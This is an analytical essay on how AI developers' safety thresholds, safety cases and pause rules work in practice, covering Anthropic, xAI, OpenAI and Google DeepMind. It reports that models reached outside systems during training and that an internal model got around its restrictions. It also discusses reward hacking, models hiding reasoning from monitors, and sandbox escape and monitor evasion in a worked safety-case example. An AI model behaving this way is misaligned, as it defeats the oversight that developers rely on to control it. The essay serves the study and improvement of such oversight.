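On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. The ASL-3 security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop, but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Anthropic called the revision minor. Stopping a skilled employee with legitimate access may be too much to expect of any fast-growing company, but if so, that was already true when Anthropic wrote the standard. An outsider can't tell from the dates whether Anthropic corrected a mistake or lowered a requirement it was about to miss.

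The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the Opus 4.6 report. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced most of the fixed links between thresholds and safeguards with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. It also dropped the pause pledge. Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which any company can do without a policy.

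*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes Anthropic's main justification for the new policy as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to build safeguards and others didn't, it would fall behind, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's other justification was that the old policy had created perverse incentives.

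With any criteria gate, the more a company has to do when a model crosses a threshold, the stronger its incentive to find that the model hasn't. Weakening the consequences makes an honest measurement more likely, but it also makes the measurement less useful, since less depends on it.

Critics objected mostly to the loss of the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and saw flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, later listed the abandonment of unilateral commitments among the reasons to doubt what Anthropic stood for. In a reply that thezvi reproduced, Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also defended the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a developer raises standards for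 everyone by showing that responsible development is possible. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

The collective action argument is serious, but competitors existed in 2023 too. The pledge was valuable because it would apply when stopping was hard. Still, a company that no longer intends to keep such a pledge does better to withdraw it publicly than to leave it in place and conclude that every model falls just short of the threshold.

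Some of the goals on the new roadmap are artifacts. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic marked as complete a goal to write a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Others are closer to criteria. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build a method that finds jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run between April and September, and announced that it had met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The comparison is fairly demanding, but Anthropic both ran it and judged the result.

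Risk Reports state their conclusions in words such as "very low" and "low". The August report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also corrected an earlier rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had found a long-standing gap in its safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and the company now says that one risk it had rated "very low" was really "low". Admitting this was honest, but neither rating would have triggered a halt.

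### The revised thresholds in the August report

Section 1.3 of the August 2026 Risk Report lists the changes to the policy since February. Two concern thresholds, one for automating AI research and the other for novel biological and chemical weapons. The rest concern redactions, the dates that reports cover, and how the company governs and reviews the reports.

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the research threshold referred to compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities and said the clarification didn't significantly change the policy.

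The two readings can set very different thresholds. Suppose the rate of progress grows with the square root of researchers' productivity, because experiments also need computing power that doesn't increase when people work faster. Doubling productivity would then speed up progress by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, and productivity would have to quadruple to double the rate of progress. Someone who had read the threshold as being about productivity would have expected Anthropic to reach it much sooner.

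Anthropic changed the weapons threshold on 26 May, in version 3.3, and said the new wording better tracked the threat of concern. Thezvi observed that the threshold now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, and worried that this leaves out other ways a model might help. According to Amodei, Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available in June. The timing doesn't prove that the company changed the threshold to suit a model, but a company that wants to avoid that suspicion would do better to make such changes when no release is near.

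Thezvi doesn't expect any frontier developer to apply its thresholds literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find another reason to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is below the threshold but obviously dangerous. He accepts that rules sometimes need to be loosened, but he wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count, because "you should expect rationalizations to occur as you rush to make releases".

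### Is 1.97 less than two?

In August, Anthropic thought that AI was speeding up its research considerably but did not believe it had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outside reviewers from METR then examined this judgement. In an earlier review of the February report, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion.

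METR had much better access for its study of research speed, for which it analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication of that review, though it made no redactions.

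In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, the report's cutoff date, was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public report said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's numbers.

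Nobody can measure the speed of AI research to within 1.5%, the margin by which 1.97 falls below the threshold of 2. The factor is a ratio between the current pace and a baseline, so lowering the estimate of the baseline by 2% would raise 1.97 to 2.01. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, in its wider study, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide for a threshold of 2 to settle a close case by itself.

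The definition also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to things like more staff or computing power, and that continuing the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Reasonable people with the same data can disagree about both judgements. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the later report and thought the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have already been crossed.

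Outsiders can't settle the matter for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His reason is plausible, and it would apply to almost any evidence about this threshold. An outside reviewer with full access is probably the best available check, but the public then has to trust the reviewer.

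### What Anthropic activated in November

Anthropic disclosed the decision in the documents for its stock market flotation. In the first version, filed on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that it had "in the past not identified" one in time and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

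Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not claim that a current model had crossed the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says that Anthropic didn't think that model had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an observed or expected doubling.

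Letting expected acceleration meet the criterion avoids the lag in OpenAI's similar criterion for self-improvement, but it replaces a measurement with a forecast. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news item citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. This fits the filing, and that part appears to be the company's plan for what to do at the research threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and models. It also plans ambitious security research,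 systematic tests of alignment, stronger testing of its safeguards and further risk reports. It had already met the roadmap's red-teaming goal, a version of the stronger safeguard testing, in October.

None of this requires Anthropic to stop or slow its research, though it has separately delayed a training run. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On 10 November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied, which under the original approach it was supposed to know before a model reached the threshold.

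The threshold led to a public admission and a plan for closer monitoring, which could be very useful. But it no longer works as a gate, because the research it concerns can continue while Anthropic carries out the plan. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing toward AI that can improve itself.

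### Precise limits at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, avoided much of this argument by using numbers. One of the limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is for MASK, a test of honesty. A model may lie in fewer than one in two cases. METR was still quoting this framework in its comparison of company policies that December.

MASK, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it believes. It then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as speaking for a company with something to hide, and checks whether its statement contradicts its belief. The dishonesty rate is the share of cases with a contradiction, and a model that lies in 49 cases out of 100 passes the gate.

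These situations put pressure on the model to lie, so a rate of 49% doesn't mean that it lies to ordinary users half the time. But several leading models already met the limit when MASK came out, which suggests that xAI chose a figure its models could reach. It reported 43% for Grok 4 and, three months later, 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so the newer model passed even though it was less honest by xAI's own measure. On a test with 1,000 cases, a score of 49% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so chance could decide whether such a model passes.

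xAI uses MASK as a criterion for the risk of losing control of a model, and an average is a poor fit for that. A model that lied in 40% of cases, always about trivial matters, would do worse than one that lied in only 2%, always to hide sabotage.

The framework is stricter about dangerous biological and chemical information, where the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. Whether that is strict enough depends on how many times someone can try. If every rewording of a question had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, a person who tried 20 times would have a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. At a limit of 1%, the figure would be 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can block a user who keeps asking, but the example shows why a persistent attacker may still have a good chance of success when the failure rate per question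 is small.

Outsiders can at least argue that a numerical limit of 50% is too high, but it is hard to dispute "acceptable" until the company reveals what it has accepted. Yet the introduction to xAI's framework says the company "may utilize" its thresholds, and a precise threshold that a company might not use isn't much firmer than a vague one.

### Exceptions that become routine

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped past the rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets. In 1985, NASA had found that the main seal in a related joint had burned through on an earlier flight. It had then imposed a launch constraint, which meant that the shuttle was not supposed to fly until somebody had resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint.

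The manager responsible for the boosters waived the launch constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. The presidential commission on the accident found that the senior officials who decided on that last launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. The criterion was clear enough and the danger was real, but six flights in a row passed the gate with the problem unfixed.

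Each safe return made the next waiver look more reasonable. Managers had come to expect some damage to the seals and no longer saw it as a reason to stop. But six successes are weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, six in a row would still return safely 53% of the time.

AI companies rarely publish waivers as such. Some write exceptions into the policy beforehand, as OpenAI did with its allowance for less careful competitors. A company can also change a rule after missing it, as Anthropic did with its three-month testing interval. A test run four months after the previous one then complies with the new rule, so there is no waiver to count.

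## Can a safety case join the document to a criterion?

A safety case is a document, so a gate that requires one can fail as the Nimrod's did. But its author has to claim that a system meets a stated criterion and set out the reasoning from the evidence to that claim, so a reviewer can look for a faulty step.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Several recent safety cases for AI have three parts. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement, evidence as an item that establishes facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. For example, the claim might be that a model can't carry out a cyberattack by itself. The evidence might be that it failed a set of hacking tasks, and the argument might be that any real attack would need the skills those tasks test.

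A system card can report the same failures without explaining what they mean for safety, but a safety case has to state how they support its conclusion. A reviewer can then accept every test result and still reject the conclusion, perhaps because some real attacks don't require any of the skills tested.

A safety case starts from a top claim about the whole system and breaks it into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. The top claim should be more specific than "This model is acceptably safe". A useful one specifies the system, what people will use it for, the harm to be avoided, how much risk of that harm is acceptable, and how long the claim should hold.

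A safety case also needs to state its assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving, and the conditions under which it lapses. Safety engineers use "defeater" for a doubt that, if justified, would break a step of the argument, and a good author looks for defeaters before the reviewer does.

### A worked example: continuing a training run

Suppose a developer has stopped a reinforcement learning run after two weeks and wants to continue it for two more. The model runs code in a sandbox while a monitor checks its actions. The developer's top claim is that the chance of the model harming a computer system outside the company during the additional two weeks is at most 1 in 1,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

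For the harm to happen, the model has to make a serious attempt to get out, the sandbox has to fail, and the monitor has to miss the escape until it is too late. The probability of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(escape | attempt) × P(missed | escape),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The team argues that these probabilities are at most 1 in 5, 1 in 20 and 1 in 10, which multiply to 1 in 1,000.

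| Part of the case | What the team writes | Why a reviewer might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model saved on day 14, with a tool for running code and no internet access | The model can also reach a file store that it shares with other runs |
| Acceptable risk | At most 1 in 1,000 over two weeks | The company has ten such runs going at once |
| Attempt | At most 1 in 5, because the model made no attempt in the first two weeks | One quiet fortnight is weak evidence |
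| Escape | At most 1 in 20, because 60 practice attacks on the sandbox all failed | The attackers used a weaker model, or gave up sooner than this one would |
| Missed | At most 1 in 10, because the monitor caught all 30 planted examples of misbehaviour | The planted examples were easier to spot than a real escape |
| Assumption | The monitor works as well on a model that has escaped as on any other | A model that can get out may also be good at hiding |
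| Lapse | The case expires after two weeks, or at once if the model gets a new tool or tries to escape | Nobody has the job of checking |

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A sandbox that failed 1 time in 20 would withstand all 60 attacks only about 5% of the time, so 60 failed attacks are fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. The 30 planted examples provide about equally good evidence for the monitor. The evidence about attempts is much weaker. A model with a 1-in-5 chance of trying to escape in any given fortnight would still make no attempt in the first fortnight 80% of the time. The team would need about 14 comparable fortnights without an attempt to support its figure as well as the other two.

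A careful reviewer would therefore tell the team to assume that the model will try. That raises the total to 1 in 200, five times the limit. The team could meet the limit by showing that the sandbox fails at most 1 time in 100, but this would take about 300 attacks in a row without a success, instead of 60. One of the extra 240 attacks might succeed and reveal a hole to fix.

More attacks wouldn't test the assumption. If the monitor misses half of all escaped models instead of a tenth, the team's original total also rises to 1 in 200, however many planted examples the monitor caught inside the sandbox. To test the assumption, the team would have to let models escape from a practice sandbox into a second, sealed one and see whether the monitor detected them.

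The reviewer might also object to the limit itself. A company with ten such runs going all year would face 260 fortnights of risk at 1 in 1,000 each, or about a 23% chance of at least one harmful escape. The format requires the team to state a limit, but someone else has to decide whether it is strict enough. Real developers can seldom quantify the risk of an escape, so many safety cases rely on verbal arguments, which make the same objections harder to settle.

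### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, after its models had twice reached outside systems during training or testing, OpenAI published guidelines that call for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Full safety cases are still a goal, and OpenAI is still writing the framework that would codify its practices. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They don't cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

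Many of the technical recommendations concern reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI recommends that both AI agents and people check training tasks for opportunities to do this, and that developers adjust the graders, which score the model's work, to penalise cheating. It also recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to leave out the incriminating parts. That would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. To test containment, OpenAI recommends using copies of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach.

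These are mostly instructions for doing the work well. A safety case can record that a team followed them, but a reviewer who checks only for the record is applying an artifact gate. The clearest criterion, in The Indian Express's description, is that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set specific thresholds for blocking the run. This addresses one of the worst problems with behavioural tests. But OpenAI lets the developer choose the threshold, and a low rate of recognition could also mean that the model still recognises tests but has stopped mentioning it.

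OpenAI also asks for dissents, or pre-mortems, according to thezvi's outline of the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that the project has already gone badly and explain how it happened. A written dissent is still an artifact, and a team could produce a weak one, but it gives reviewers a list of places to look, which the Nimrod's reviewers could have used. It will probably be much better if its author didn't help write the safety case and won't suffer for delaying the run.

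The approval rule is stronger. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run. Suppose each of these three has an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they read independently, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one notices it. If they all rely on the same summary, the chance could be little better than 50%. A manager can also have a veto without a criterion for when to use it. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

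OpenAI wants the senior managers responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This is a sensible attempt to address the conflict of interest when the people writing a safety case are also responsible for the schedule, since a manager who gains from finishing on time would now also lose from a bad safety case. It could backfire if managers learn that the easiest way to get a good review is to record fewer incidents. Detecting incidents and storing the evidence independently of those managers would help, and OpenAI recommends keeping uneditable transcripts of what models do.

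If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This is a real criterion, because a timer can trigger the pause without anyone's judgement. But it only tests whether staff responded, so an engineer who acknowledges an alert and then misjudges it has satisfied the rule. IT之家 gives no figure for the time limit, but OpenAI's practice in August gives some idea of the scale. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The August rule is stricter in one way, since staff who are still unsure have to pause. On those August timings, a model could go on acting for up to an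 hour, about 100 times as long as the 35 seconds that OpenAI now needs to stop it after someone decides to.

In November, OpenAI linked safety documents to the software that runs its models. Its Control Room, a central system for stopping models, gives every research job an identifier, and the software running a model requests permission from Control Room before returning an answer. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again. A hurried team therefore can't easily skip the gate, but software can check only that someone approved the justification, not whether they should have.

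Under the guidelines, if a safety case turns out to be wrong, developers should also be able to trace everything the misaligned model went on to influence, such as training data it wrote or work it graded, so that they can remove the effects. Without a record of this influence, a developer could stop using the model and still pass its faults to the next one.

OpenAI leaves open the most important criterion, an overall level of risk above which a run must stop. Neither thezvi's outline nor the press accounts mention one. The outline includes completeness about residual risk, but a complete list can still contain large risks. Thezvi also worries about relying on lists, presumably because the worst danger may be one that nobody has listed. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards prevented it or the model gave up. The worked example shows why this matters,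 since a team that records only successful escapes has no evidence about how often its model tries to escape.

Thezvi doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, but thinks it would be far better than current practice. He is right to distinguish following the guidelines from making a safety case, since most of the items are only parts of one. A developer could include every item without arguing that together they are enough for the run in question.

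### Outside access

The guidelines include audits, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI described their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". Depending on the assessment, the assessors can get unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and talk to the staff responsible.

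Apollo's part looks a lot like a safety case. Six of its people are to spend four months inside OpenAI assessing whether a model could secretly work against the company. They will examine four claims: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The claims partly back each other up. For example, if the tests are too weak to bring out subversion, records of internal use might still reveal it. But all the behavioural evidence becomes less convincing if the claim about detection is false, because a model could then have attempted subversion without anyone noticing.

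Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than no disclosure, but readers may get conclusions without the evidence they need to check them.

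OpenAI's named approvers for a training run are its own executives, so an assessor who finds a flaw has to persuade one of them to veto the run. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions on whether the protections at each stage are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, wording that doesn't commit it to a review.

### What reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case

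In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers tried to reject that argument, each spending about a day a week on it for three months.

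The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns. Then they built their own model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm, checked each logical step and the evidence for it, and wrote counter-cases. In one exercise, they used probability theory to weigh how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They learned something from it, but it produced no directly useful result.

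DeepMind's argument has a simple form:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the premise about Gemini with tests, and the reviewers praised the tests and the argument's unusual clarity. Their most serious objection was to the premise about what harm requires. If a model can cause severe harm without much stealth, a test showing that it is bad at stealth doesn't establish that it is safe.

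The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

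The CrowdStrike example is convincing, since a scheming model could make a change that looks like an honest mistake. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the reviewers, who had to supply their own definition of severe harm, set the financial threshold at losses above $1 billion, and Knight's were well below that. Both incidents were also accidents. They show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous change, but a model trying to cause one would still need to know where to make it.

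DeepMind based the premise partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It labelled the supporting evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with how companies have historically supervised their employees. A check for completeness would miss this fault because there was text under the heading.

The reviewers also found basic information missing. The paper contained no model of the system, so they couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. The paper did not define severe harm, and elsewhere DeepMind had left it to society to decide what counts as severe. The reviewers also couldn't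 tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment or whether it was a research exercise.

They asked for the argument to explain what behaviour would invalidate the case. DeepMind's policy assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, later models would stay below the capability level until the next regular round of tests. But some of the abilities that Gemini lacks, according to the case, such as understanding its own situation, also make a model more useful. DeepMind was therefore probably improving the abilities whose absence made its model safe, so an expiry condition is especially important.

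The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind beyond an initial clarification and an invitation to comment on a draft. They worked from published material, so Google may have a system model or hazard analysis that they didn't see. They also reviewed only one safety case, chosen partly because its authors had been so open. That isn't enough to show how good AI safety cases are in general, since unpublished ones could be better or much worse.

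The review took about four person-months of work over three months, longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release. To get this kind of review before continuing each training run, a company would need full-time reviewers who already knew its systems, or would have to reuse most of the argument from one run to the next.

### Established practice or a new method

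Safety cases came to AI from older industries, and people disagree about how much of the original method to keep. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) was an early argument for using them. It proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to deploy. It defined "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk. This ties the document to a criterion but leaves someone else to decide what risk is unacceptable, and OpenAI's guidelines had much the same gap two years later.

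In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI developers have since departed from established safety-case practice and that the foundations of their approach need rethinking. All three work at the University of York, as did Kelly, who drew up the list of traps that Haddon-Cave recommended.

The case for adapting the method starts with how a language model differs from an aircraft. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can trace how the failure of one part affects the others. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover what a language model can do only after training it. There is often no agreed right answer to test it against, so developers instead show that it is no worse than an existing system, which may never have passed a safety assessment itself. A supplier may also change its model without notifying the companies that build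 products on it.

Lee and colleagues studied AI safety-case papers, sorted the types of claim, argument and evidence in them, and built reusable templates from them. They then applied their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. This is a reasonable first trial, but it is one case with much lower stakes than training a frontier model, and it doesn't show that the templates improve decisions.

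Most of the basics missing in the DeepMind review had nothing to do with the peculiarities of AI. A developer can describe which tools a model has, who will use it and what counts as severe harm without understanding how the model works inside. Railway and nuclear engineers routinely supply this kind of information, so on these points Feakins and colleagues have the better argument. It is much harder to list every way a model could cause harm, or to infer from a few tests that it lacks an ability. Established methods wouldn't be enough for this, because they depend on knowing how the system is supposed to work.

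Habli himself, working with Alexander and Hawkins, found that established practice is also less proven than its reputation suggests. Borrowing the older method would give reviewers more to check but wouldn't ensure that they check it.

A safety case goes out of date especially fast during reinforcement learning, and nobody can rewrite and review the argument after every update. Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements, so that the case changes as new results arrive. This could work well for a subclaim such as the monitor's detection rate, where a fall below the limit could stop the run automatically. But it would work badly for the premise that severe harm requires stealth, because no measurement from the run would show that the premise was wrong. A person has to reconsider such claims, and the safety case should specify who does this and when.

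## Have gates at AI companies stopped or delayed risky steps?

AI companies stopped or delayed several risky steps in 2025 and 2026. In a couple of cases a model had come close to a written threshold, but more often managers decided to stop after an incident or a bad test result. In the best-known older cases, companies went ahead early or in a hurry.

### Steps taken early or in a hurry

By late 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board whose job was to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

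Microsoft went ahead without the approval this gate required. It already had the model, so the gate worked only if someone there remembered, or chose, to ask. OpenAI's directors had a related complaint, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic. They found that Altman "had not been forthcoming" on matters including a breach of the safety board's protocols. The summary does not identify the breach.

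OpenAI tested GPT-4o for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in May 2024, as the first version of its Preparedness Framework required. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the tests into about a week to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. One person told the paper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

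OpenAI rated GPT-4o no higher than "medium" risk, which met its condition for release, so we can't tell from the outcome whether a bad result would have delayed the launch. A week may also be enough for some tests. In April 2025, The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. It quoted Johannes Heidecke, who was in charge of preparedness, as replying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation can speed up tests that a computer scores, but it helps less with studies in which human experts spend weeks trying to misuse a model.

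Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, until about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it intended to publish a card when the model became generally available. If that is right, Google tested the model before release but published the card afterwards. But the public was already using the model, and a company that can postpone a document by calling a release experimental has considerable control over when the gate applies.

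### Delays that followed a written threshold

In February 2025, safety staff at Anthropic warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. If the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold and Anthropic couldn't immediately provide the required safeguards, its policy called for a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing the launch.

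According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, Amodei then told the team to take the time it needed, although competitors were preparing their own launches and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful".

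Anthropic probably waited for the test results largely because the written threshold gave staff a specific question to settle, and the answer determined what the company had to do. But the gate only made Anthropic wait, and the result was convenient. The company would have faced a much harder decision if the tests had gone the other way.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* also applies during development, had a larger effect in August 2026. When OpenAI found on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Astra having reached this threshold, it paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements, but OpenAI wrote that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to moving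 safety and alignment work.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that researchers would be unable to proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met.

The threshold's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face breach in July, which had already led OpenAI to tighten its security. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down and said the new measures weren't solely a response to the breach. However, OpenAI treated Astra more strictly than its other strong models. It required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools for every model at least as capable as one called Sol, but for Astra it required monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI attributed this extra requirement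 to the finding of 7 August, so the threshold did affect how the company worked.

OpenAI's framework determined when work had to stop, but the company defined the security requirements for resuming only in the weeks after the breach, and it was still putting them into practice in mid-August. A company that sets such requirements afterward could choose ones it already meets. OpenAI apparently didn't, since it reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

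OpenAI released Astra to its first customers less than a month after the warning. Unless OpenAI discloses its original planned release date, outsiders can't tell whether the pause delayed the release or only some of the research around it.

### Pauses after an incident

In several other cases, OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong. In 2026 it took an internal model offline to build new safeguards, after the model had got around instructions and restrictions to complete its tasks. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and an OpenAI employee who posts as roon said the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress somewhat. Staff were already using the model, so any checks it had passed before internal deployment had not been enough. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praised the pause and the candid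 report on it, but warned against fixing one symptom at a time while the model's underlying tendency to evade restrictions remains.

The breach of Hugging Face in July led to a much broader stop. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then examined workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment while it strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

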